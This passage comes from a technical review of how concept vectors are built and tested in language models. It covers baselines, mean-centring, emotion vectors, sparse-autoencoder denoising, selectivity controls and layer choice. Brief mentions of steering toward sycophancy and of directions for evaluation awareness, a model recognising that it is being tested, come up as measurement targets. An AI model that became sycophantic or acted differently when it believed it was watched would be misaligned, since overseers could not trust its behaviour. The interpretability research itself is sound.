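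Measurements from an open model are consistent with this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied Lindsey's recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, again with 100 baseline words. The resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.032. If the baseline mean had been far from the mean of the 500 concepts, the vectors would all have contained the same large offset and pointed in similar directions. A cosine of 0.032 implies that the shared offset makes up only about 3% of a vector's squared length, so subtracting the mean of the 500 concepts instead of the baseline mean would have given vectors with a cosine of about 0.98 to the originals.

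A baseline made up of a different kind of word has a different mean, however many words it contains. Lindsey's list consists mostly of concrete nouns such as desks, gondolas and vinegar, with a dozen or so abstract ones such as justice and patience. In Gemma, the direction along which the 500 vectors vary most accounts for 18.4% of their variance and is nearly parallel to an axis that separates concrete from abstract prompts. Prompts about concrete objects average +2,661 on that axis and prompts about abstract concepts average −2,777, a gap larger than the average length of a concept vector (4,664). If the baseline words follow the same pattern, replacing a concrete baseline with an abstract one could change every vector drastically.

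Such a change would probably affect behaviour as well. Replacing a vector's component along this axis with one from a concept that Gemma rarely detected lowered the rate at which the model reported an inserted thought from 66.1% to 39.0%. The opposite replacement raised it from 8.8% to 34.2%. Swapping one mixed list of baseline words for another is therefore a minor concern, but changing the kind of word is a serious one. Repeating the steering experiments with a purely abstract baseline would test this concern directly.

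### Mean-centring and the shared component

The same algebra explains a problem with using one unrelated baseline for many concepts. Let μ be the mean activation on one concept's texts, μ̄ the average of those means over all the concepts, and μ_B the baseline mean. Then

μ − μ_B = (μ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μ_B)

The first bracket is specific to the concept, while the second is the same for every concept in the study. If the concepts' own parts are 1 unit long and perpendicular to each other, and the shared part is 2 units long and perpendicular to all of them, any two of the concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. The vectors look closely related even though the concepts have nothing in common.

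Activations in language models scatter around a point some distance from zero, so without a baseline to subtract, the mean activation of any group of texts consists largely of this common offset. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) removed the offset by subtracting the mean activation on a sample of general training text. Unlike matched pairs, this method doesn't require examples of an opposite concept. To steer stories towards fantasy, a researcher needs only some fantasy stories and some ordinary text.

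One comparison of the two versions lists the tokens that each vector most promotes in GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

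Centring also improved vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues' measurements of the offset did not predict where the gains occurred, although they had expected centring to help most where the offset was most pronounced.

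When a study covers many concepts, the average over all of them can be the baseline, which removes the second bracket. Gangloff tested this baseline against four alternatives on 136 mathematical concepts. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A structure's parent is a more general structure that includes it, as monoids include groups. The last column shows how reliably texts about a structure score higher on its parent than on an unrelated structure.

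| Construction | Separation of concepts (AUROC) | Average cosine between vectors | Parent against unrelated (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Minus generic mathematics | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Minus generic mathematics, general mathematics direction removed | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Minus generic mathematics, top ten principal components removed | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
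| Minus the mean over all concepts | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Centred vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way, and their average cosine of zero is not in itself evidence for centring. Centring does give higher AUROCs, which is evidence for it, though removing principal components separates the concepts almost as well.

The shared component also affects steering. When Gangloff steered strongly along vectors built against generic mathematics, 94% of the words in the output were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". At a moderate strength in a 32-billion-parameter model, adding the parent's vector to a text about one of its special cases raised the reading for the parent by 0.27 standard deviations and the reading for the special case by 0.23. With centred vectors, the increases were 0.20 and 0.05, so the effect was slightly weaker but much more specific to the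 parent.

Centring subtracts the average over mathematical concepts, which removes what they have in common. The centred vector for "group" no longer contains what distinguishes mathematics from cooking. This makes it better for telling groups from rings than for finding mathematics in a mixed set of documents.

### How the emotion vectors are built

Sofroniew and colleagues combined the centred baseline with a balanced set of texts and a cleaning step. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then took the mean for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171. To clean the resulting vectors, they collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the top principal components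 that together explain 50% of the variance in those activations, and removed these components from every emotion vector.

Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so differences between topics cancel. Anything typical of Claude's stories in general also cancels, as does whatever all the emotions have in common. The vector for "afraid" therefore describes how fear differs from the average emotion on the list, not how a frightened character differs from one with no feelings. The average includes the fear stories, but this only shortens the vector by 1/171 and doesn't change its direction.

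The list of words matters here, as the baseline words did in the bread example. Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly written stories in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Of the 171 vectors, 93 fell on the negative side of the main axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Hollowell compared the vectors with human ratings of the words and traced this tilt to the list rather than to Gemma. A list with more pleasant words would have a different average, which would shift every vector.

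The cleaning step deals with differences that the balanced design misses. For each neutral component p, scaled to length 1, it replaces v with v − (v · p)·p, which removes the part of v along p. The reasoning is that a direction along which neutral text varies a lot is unlikely to be specific to emotion. In the earlier wedding example, the vector without noise was (1,0.5), with the concept along the first axis and formality along the second. If neutral texts vary mainly in formality, p is (0,1) and the cleaned vector is (1,0), which contains only the concept.

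Cleaning can also move the direction away from the concept. If the neutral texts vary along (0.6,0.8) because they also differ somewhat in the concept, cleaning turns (1,0.5) into (0.4,−0.3) and lowers its cosine with the concept from 0.89 to 0.80. The neutral texts therefore need as much care as the emotional ones.

The cleaning step seems to have mattered little for the main findings. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced token-to-token fluctuations but that the uncleaned vectors gave the same qualitative results. They also say that some confounds probably remain. In Hollowell's replication, the step removed 18% of the vectors' variance. The main axis of the cleaned vectors explained 26.7% of the remaining variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

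### Cleaning with sparse autoencoders

Removing principal components takes out directions that look irrelevant. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, instead amplify the directions that look relevant. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large dictionary. The one they used for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 latents. Their method, SDCV, works as follows:

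1. Run the autoencoder on activations from texts with and without the concept.
2. Score each latent by the difference between its average values in the two groups, divided by a measure of its spread within them.
3. Multiply the values of the k highest-scoring latents by a factor m, and leave the rest alone.
4. Convert the result back into activations, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and compute the mean difference as usual.

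For the mean difference, this amounts to a simple correction:

v′ = v + (m − 1)·Σ Δzⱼ·wⱼ

The sum runs over the selected latents, wⱼ is a latent's direction, and Δzⱼ is the difference between its average values in the two groups. "Denoising" here means enlarging the selected part of the vector so that the rest matters less, without removing anything. How well this works depends on how well the latents are selected.

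Zhao and colleagues measured success as the share of 50 prompts on which the output showed the desired behaviour, minus the share without steering. Their results for Llama were:

| Concept | Mean difference | Mean difference with SDCV | Linear probe | Linear probe with SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Accepting correction | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
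| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

Every concept improved, by an average of about 7 percentage points for the mean difference and 9 for the probe. The typical gain for the mean difference is small, since 6 points is three prompts out of 50. SDCV also had more settings to tune, with seven values of k and five of m. With 35 combinations to try, a gain of a few prompts could be luck unless the researchers chose the settings on separate prompts. The 16-point gain for political speech is harder to explain by luck.

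In another test with probe vectors for three concepts, amplifying the latents that the method had not selected usually made steering worse. In some cases it made little difference, which suggests that the selection misses part of the concept. The method also requires an autoencoder trained for the model, whereas centring requires only more texts.

Some mean differences may combine several meanings worth separating. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering with a plain mean difference produced text on very different topics. It replaced the vector with a set of basis vectors, each of which produced text on more closely related topics. On average, the basis vectors also shifted the output in a more consistent direction than the mean difference did, at every strength tested.

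## Testing whether a reading is selective

A concept vector gives every text a score, even text unrelated to the concept. The reading is selective if the score rises for that concept and not for other concepts, particular words or the format of the prompt. Selectivity depends partly on how researchers turn an activation into a score.

### Dot products, cosines and centring

The reading defined earlier is a dot product divided by the length of v. Some studies use the cosine instead, which also divides by the length of the activation. Suppose v points along (1,0), and the activations of two texts, measured from the reference point, are (1,0) and (3,3). Their readings are 1 and 3, but their cosines are 1 and 0.71. The second text has more of the concept, but the concept makes up a smaller share of its difference from the reference point.

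Centring an activation means subtracting the reference point before scoring. With dot products and a single concept, centring leaves the AUROC unchanged, but with cosines it can reverse the order of the texts. Without centring, a shared offset of (0,10) would move the two texts above to (1,10) and (3,13), and their cosines would become 0.10 and 0.22. Centring also matters when we compare several concepts on the same text, even with dot products, because the reference point scores higher on some concept vectors than on others.

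*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a version that takes the activation's cosine with the mean activation for texts that have the concept and subtracts its cosine with the mean activation for texts that don't.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Without it, large irrelevant variation in some directions can obscure the concept.

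Suppose the first number in an activation is unrelated to emotion and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second separates joy from fear and has a standard deviation of 0.3. From a small sample, we estimate the mean for fear as (0, 0) and the mean for joy as (2, 1), where the 2 is sampling error. A new joyful text at (−5, 1) is then closer to the fear mean (squared distance 26) than to the joy mean (49). Dividing each number by its standard deviation moves the joy mean to (0.2, 3.3) and the text to (−0.5, 3.3). The squared distances become 11.4 to fear and 0.5 to joy, so the text is correctly labeled as joy.

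The effect on real activations can be large. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in models that accept text, audio and images, using 375 samples split evenly among five emotions. When they assigned each activation to the emotion with the nearest mean, accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.40, compared with 0.20 for guessing. After whitening, accuracy exceeded 0.90. They attribute the poor raw result to one or two principal components that dominate the means of all five emotions.

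When the two groups are the same size, choosing the nearest whitened mean is equivalent to reading along the whitened difference Σ⁻¹v and putting the threshold at the midpoint. The gain therefore may not carry over to steering.

Whitening also makes it essential to score samples that were not used for fitting. The main model in this study has 3,584 numbers per activation, far more than there were samples, so full whitening can place all the fitted samples at equal distances from one another. If the groups are the same size, each sample is then nearest to its own group's mean, even if the labels are random. Wang and colleagues guard against this with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the procedure to four-fifths of the samples and scoring the rest.

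### Tokens, units and thresholds

A text has one activation per token, so scoring the whole text requires a rule for combining them. Researchers may use the last token, the average over tokens or the highest-scoring token. If one token in a 100-token text scores 5 and the others score 0, the average is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. The maximum suits a concept that appears in one phrase, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

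The result also needs a unit, because a reading of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing how much readings vary on ordinary text. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes that researchers report each measurement's input population, its unit, the checks behind it and, for comparisons between stages of training, the smallest change it can detect. Wilam measures individual neurons, expressing each response in standard deviations on ordinary input and estimating the noise by repeating the measurement with a fresh set of prompts. The same procedure can also be applied to residual stream directions.

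Using a reading as a detector also requires a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still do badly on rare concepts. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the texts with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of all texts have the concept, 95% of the flagged texts will have it. That share drops to 15% if only one text in 100 has the concept, even though the AUROC is the same.

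### Three tests of selectivity

Detection is the easiest test to pass because it requires only that texts with the concept score higher than texts without it, and any other difference between the groups can help a probe pass. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports that probes in six models had reached an AUROC of 1.000 at telling emotional vignettes from neutral ones, although the vignettes contained no emotion words. But emotional stories tend to be vivid, so a probe for vividness might score just as well. The paper therefore adds vivid stories without emotion to its set of 480 texts.

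To check that the score stays low for other concepts, we need texts about those concepts. Gangloff's mathematical vectors failed this test when the baseline was generic mathematics. Texts about a structure scored 96% as high on its parent's vector as the parent's own texts did. On an unrelated structure's vector, they scored 86% as high as that structure's own texts, so the vectors mostly measured what the concepts had in common. After centring on the mean over all concepts, the figures fell to 76% for parents and −3% for unrelated structures.

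Topics can cause the same problem. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, covers each emotion with stories on three topics. Grief, for instance, appears in stories about bereavement, a ruined career and a broken relationship. If a model's activations represented only the topic, the activations for grief over a death would be closer to those for other emotions about a death than to those for grief over a ruined career.

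Last, we test whether the reading beats surface words by comparing the vector's score with that of a simple classifier trained only on word counts from the same texts. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) finds that the result depends heavily on the concept. For toxicity, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.93 and 0.95 of probes that use activations. For sentiment, they reached 0.83 against 0.97, because counting individual words misses the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

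Another way to control for words is to hold them fixed. Wilam looks for neurons that respond to loops in Python code by comparing prompts where "for" begins a loop with prompts where the same word appears in a comment or a string. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's removes the response to the word itself.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe may also score highly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

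Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's accuracy was 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its slight lead on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

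This kind of selectivity concerns a probe's ability to memorise and is narrower than the selective reading discussed here. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the design of the control. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal model for such a task would only memorise, so the task is a poor imitation of language.

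For concept vectors, a simpler control is to shuffle the labels across the texts, rebuild the vector and score texts that played no part in building it. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it doesn't, something other than the concept is leaking into the score. Passing this control is a low bar, however, as results for ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) illustrate:

| Method | Accuracy |
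|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest mean activation | 52.1% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Linear probe | 63.6% |

The nearest-mean method scores far above the shuffled control but slightly below word counts. Shuffling breaks the labels' links to both words and emotions, so comparing against the shuffled control can't show which of the two a reading relies on. Directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, need both the shuffled and word-count controls for the same reason.

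Shuffling labels only within groups can rule out a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it recover an answer when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling labels among activations at the same position preserves this advantage in the control. The real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

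### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of concept detectors described here, *AXBENCH*. They tested two layers in each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, such as terms for programming errors. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 new texts for evaluation.

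The evaluation also included hard negatives, which use a related word in the wrong sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money. Each method scored every token, and the results use the average over the text. Average AUROCs for the main methods were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 |
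| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The mean difference had the highest average, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. ReFT-r1 did better in three of the four settings but fell behind on average because it scored 0.869 in the fourth. The mean difference therefore did as well as the trained detectors without needing any training.

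Word counts scored within 0.03 of the mean difference, so this benchmark is weak evidence that the vectors detect more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues say that the concept descriptions are often skewed towards individual words and miss higher-level abstractions. The task may also be easier because GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it. A vector built from these two groups could partly reflect which model wrote the text. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, so a vector that detected only authorship would score poorly on them, but the average AUROC combines both kinds of negative.

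The mean difference's advantage over word counts was much larger when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts had it. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that have the concept with the share of all texts with the concept that were flagged. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the mean difference and from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, so a user who had to set one in advance might do worse.

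### Emotions without emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on twelve user messages, each written to suggest one emotion without naming it. In the message for "happy", a parent reports a daughter's first steps. In the one for "desperate", someone has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. They took Claude's activation just before its reply and computed its cosine with each of twelve emotion vectors. The cosine was generally high between a message's activation and the vector for its intended emotion.

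The "loving" vector was less selective. It was active for all twelve messages, including those about a break-in and a stolen promotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it reflects Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. If so, what look like false alarms about the user's situation may be correct readings of the coming reply.

Twelve messages are too few to estimate an error rate, and leaving out the name of an emotion doesn't remove all emotional vocabulary. The message for "loving" contains the word "grateful", and the one for "guilty" ends with "I feel terrible". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well vocabulary alone could distinguish emotions by repeating the story-based procedure for twelve emotions with static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context. Averaging these over a story separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC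 of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics, even though the story writer was told not to name the emotion. Because Anthropic has not released the original stories, this tests the procedure rather than Claude's own vectors.

The results of a second experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues are harder to explain by vocabulary. They varied only the number in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the emotion readings changed with the dose. In a related message, the reading for "terrified" was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user claimed to feel great. The words in each pair are almost identical, so the reading must depend on what the number means in context. This is good evidence that readings for a few emotions depend on more than vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how much vocabulary contributes to the scores on other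 texts.

### Mathematical concepts

Gangloff chose mathematical concepts because, unlike emotions, they have exact definitions against which to check a vector. The study covers 201 concepts, including 101 structures such as groups and rings, 35 techniques such as induction, and 18 specific objects such as the integers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts named it. Gangloff then built centred concept vectors in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

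For 136 of the concepts, Gangloff measured how well each concept's vector separated that concept's texts from all the others. The word statistics are TF-IDF weights for words and word pairs, compressed to 512 numbers so that texts on the same subject have similar values even when they share no words.

| What represents the text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token embedding, last token | 0.49–0.50 |
| Activation, last token | 0.72–0.79 |
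| Token embeddings, average | 0.90–0.91 |
| Activations, average over tokens | 0.95–0.97 |
| Word statistics | 0.98 |

A token's embedding is its vector before the first layer, when it holds no information about the rest of the text. The rise from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.79 at the last token shows that the layers bring information about the concept to that token. Averaging over tokens works much better, but averaging the embeddings already gives 0.90, so vocabulary accounts for much of the improvement.

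Word statistics outperform the vectors in every model. The vectors might still contain information that word statistics miss, so Gangloff sorted the texts into 20 bins by their word-statistics score and measured separation within each bin. Last-token readings separated concepts at 0.59 to 0.64, and averaged activations at 0.76 to 0.80. But word statistics reached 0.86 in the same comparison, because texts in the same bin have similar but not identical scores. Some of what the activations appear to add could therefore come from vocabulary.

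The result also holds for reasoning that the models write themselves. Concept vectors detected the technique used in a solution with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for word statistics. Word statistics can do this because, for example, a solution that uses induction tends to contain "base case" even if it never mentions induction. Once Gangloff removed what word statistics could predict, the vectors were no better than chance at distinguishing techniques within the same area of mathematics.

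### Closeness without inclusion

Exact definitions also allow a stricter test of what the vectors represent. Gangloff drew a graph with an arrow from each structure to its parents, the next more general structures. For example, groups point to monoids, because a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. The distance between two structures is the number of arrows between them, ignoring direction.

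If concept vectors followed these definitions, the vector for monoids might be (1,0) and the vector for groups (1,1), with the second number standing for inverses. Texts about groups and texts about monoids would then both have a dot product of 1 with the monoid vector. With the group vector, texts about groups would score 2 and texts about monoids would score 1. The inclusion of groups in monoids would therefore show up as an asymmetry in the scores.

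The actual vectors track distance but not inclusion. Relative to a structure's own texts, texts about a more specific structure scored 42% as high at a distance of three arrows, 34% at four and 26% at five. Gangloff then ran two tests on 97 structures and 520 pairs in which one structure includes the other:

- Containment is the chance that a pair related by inclusion has a higher relative score than an unrelated pair at the same distance. It was 0.49 to 0.55.
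- Directionality is the share of included pairs in which the specific structure's texts score relatively higher on the general structure than the other way round. It was 0.54 to 0.59.

Every confidence interval included 0.5, which is chance for both tests. The earlier AUROC of 0.90 for telling parents from unrelated structures doesn't contradict this, because parents are one arrow away and unrelated structures are usually much further, so closeness alone could produce that score.

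The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so any directionality in the results can come only from the scores of each structure's own texts. These scores depend mainly on the lengths of the vectors. In the example, (1,1) is longer than (1,0), but in the real models, more specific concepts do not reliably have longer vectors.

Word statistics gave the same pattern. Their scores fell with distance, and their results on both tests were at chance. After Gangloff removed the part of the relative scores that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

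### What the vectors miss and the model represents

Gangloff concludes that concept vectors measure what a text is about, not what it asserts. "ℤ is not a field" scores about the same as "ℤ is a field". S₃, the group of permutations of three objects, scores higher on "abelian group" than the integers do, although the integers are abelian and S₃ is not. S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss commutativity. This distinction is hard to see with emotions, because texts about anger are usually angry too.

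Models can still represent more than word counts. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" from false ones, and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The false test statements were near misses, in which the object belongs to the structure's parent but not to the structure itself. The AUROC was about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe, trained on word counts, reached 0.20 on unseen structures, so vocabulary can't explain the result.

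A linear probe can therefore read the information from the activations, but the usual concept vector doesn't capture it. A mean difference built from questions and read at the name of the object does recover much of it, so the mean-difference formula isn't the obstacle. The weak results for inclusion are evidence about one combination of texts, token and baseline, and don't establish how the models represent inclusion between structures.

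## Which layers give selective readings

Each layer has its own version of a concept vector, which may give selective readings at one layer but not at another. In Claude, emotion readings at early layers depend mostly on the word being read, while those at later layers depend on what the word means in context.

### One vector per layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the mean difference after a layer is the mean difference before it plus the difference between the layer's average outputs for the two groups. Suppose v is (3,1) in the toy model for weddings, and the next layer adds (0,2) on average to wedding texts and (1,0) to the others. Then v becomes (3,1) + (−1,2) = (2,3), which has a cosine of 0.79 with the old vector. The layer also changes the spread within each group, so the AUROC can rise or fall even where v stays the same.

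Gangloff measured this drift for mathematical concepts. The vectors for one concept at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from random sets of 90 texts drifted just as fast, so the drift comes from the residual stream rather than from the concepts. The similarities between concepts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Much of the drift is a rotation that all the concepts share. When Gangloff fitted one rotation on three-quarters of the concepts and applied it to the rest, the cosine between vectors four layers apart rose from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the vectors at every layer come from the same texts and so share sampling errors.

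In practice, a vector should be used to read the layer it came from. A layer curve shows how well this works at each depth:

1. Run the model on every text and save the activation at the chosen token after each layer.
2. Compute a separate v for each layer.
3. Score held-out texts at each layer along that layer's v.
4. Plot the AUROC against depth, usually given as a fraction of the total so that models of different sizes can share a graph.

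### From the local word to the meaning in context

Sofroniew and colleagues drew a more detailed curve by comparing the emotion readings at each token and layer for pairs of prompts that differ in a word or a digit.

In one pair of prompts, a user says that things in their marriage have been really "good" or really "hard" lately, then describes the anniversary party they are throwing. At the word "good" or "hard", the "happy" readings differ most in the early layers. In the party sentence, which is identical in both prompts, the readings differ little in the early layers but substantially in the late layers. This late-layer gap is largest at "throwing" and stays small through the rest of the sentence. It is large again at the colon after "Assistant", where Claude is about to either celebrate with the user or comfort them.

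Part of this result is guaranteed, because identical words have identical embeddings and the difference over the party sentence must therefore be zero before the first layer. A difference can appear only after attention has brought information from "good" or "hard" to the later tokens. The experiment shows that the emotional part of this information becomes prominent only in the late layers.

The "terrified" reading is higher for 8,000 mg of Tylenol than for 1,000 mg, but this difference also depends on the layer. At the digit that gives the dose, the early layers show no clear difference. The difference grows in later layers, as the model combines the dose with the rest of the message, and peaks at the colon after "Assistant". It is already present in the user's cheerful words, where it seems to reflect the danger of the situation rather than the mood the user expresses.

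The depth at which a model resolves "not" depends on the token. When a user reports "feeling" or "not feeling" an emotion, the early layers give similar positive readings at the emotion word for both versions. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version drops to nearly zero. At "now", the word that ends the statement, the readings for the two versions differ even in early layers. At the colon after "Assistant", they differ only in later layers.

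The last case concerns people who are mentioned again. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people. At a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. Since "her" has no emotional content of its own, the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

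These results come from a handful of hand-written prompts in one model, with no error rate. They do agree that an early-layer vector for fear is likely to respond to the word "afraid" even when nobody is afraid.

### Why two-thirds of the way up

Sofroniew and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude because layers around that depth seem to represent, in abstract form, the emotion that shapes the next words. They also compared the similarities between emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers and found them fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. A nearby layer would therefore have given much the same similarities, but this doesn't show that two-thirds is the best depth.

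The rule carried over well to Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. Hollowell found that the map of emotions changed sharply between layers 22 and 26 and was almost constant from layer 27 to 34, a range that includes layer 31, the two-thirds point. But much of the map was present before the first layer. In the token embeddings, the main axis already had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. The correlation with ratings of emotional intensity depended more on the layers, rising from 0.18 to 0.67.

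Results from two smaller models show why the rule needs checking. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors at nearly every layer of Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the main axis of these vectors had almost no correlation with pleasantness in the first half of the model, then passed 0.60 at about 63% of the depth. In Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, the correlation had already reached 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 on one set of stories. On the other set, it was near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

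A low correlation here means that pleasantness no longer lies along the direction in which the emotion vectors vary most, but the layer may still contain the information. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed similar throughout the model, so the vector for "afraid" might still detect fear at layer 28. This could be tested with an AUROC curve, but not with a correlation with the main axis.

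### The plateau for mathematical concepts

Gangloff's study does report AUROCs by layer. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which has 28 layers:

| Layer | AUROC, last token | AUROC, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
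| 24 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 27 (last) | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Separation follows the same pattern across layers in all four models in the study. At the last token, it rises over roughly the first quarter of the layers, stays within a band of 0.05 up to the second-to-last layer, and falls at the last layer. When activations are averaged over the text, separation is high and almost flat from the start.

The layers improve on the average embeddings, but the embeddings' high overall score obscures the improvement. Among texts that the average embeddings score about equally, averaged activations from the plateau layers separate concepts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the embeddings. Part of that gain could still come from word statistics, which outperform every layer.

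The plateau may be compatible with the emotion study, where readings change a great deal between the early and late layers, because the two kinds of curve use different texts. In a typical text about fear, the words and the situation are both frightening, so a vector that responds to either will separate it from a text about calm. An AUROC over such texts could stay level while the vector changes from responding to the words to responding to the situation. The change can show up only in texts where the words and the situation don't match, such as "not afraid" or a cheerful message about an overdose.

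### The Concept Allocation Zone

Finding the single best layer also shows little about how a concept becomes readable. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) proposes describing the whole range of layers over which this happens. The figures below come from the paper's second version, released in August 2026, which corrected many figures and withdrew several claims from the original May version.

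The main measure is separation, the distance between the two group means relative to the spread within the groups:

S = ‖v‖ / √(½(T₁ + T₂))

Here T₁ and T₂ are the total variances of the two groups, summed over all the numbers in an activation. In the toy model for weddings, v has length 3.16. If we divide by the number of texts, the total variance is 2 for the wedding texts and 1 for the others, so S is 3.16/√1.5, or about 2.58.

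Two other measures accompany S. Coherence is the share of variance in the pooled activations of both groups that lies along the first principal component. Velocity is the change in S from one layer to the next, averaged over three neighbouring layers, and shows where separation is growing.

S is easy to compute at every layer, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In the example with weddings and formality, the gap is 1 and both numbers have variance 1, so S is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the variance of the second number rose to 9, S would fall to 0.32, but the AUROC along v would remain 0.76 because the reading along v doesn't depend on that number. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same S can differ in how well a classifier could separate the groups. Coherence has a similar weakness because the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the concept.

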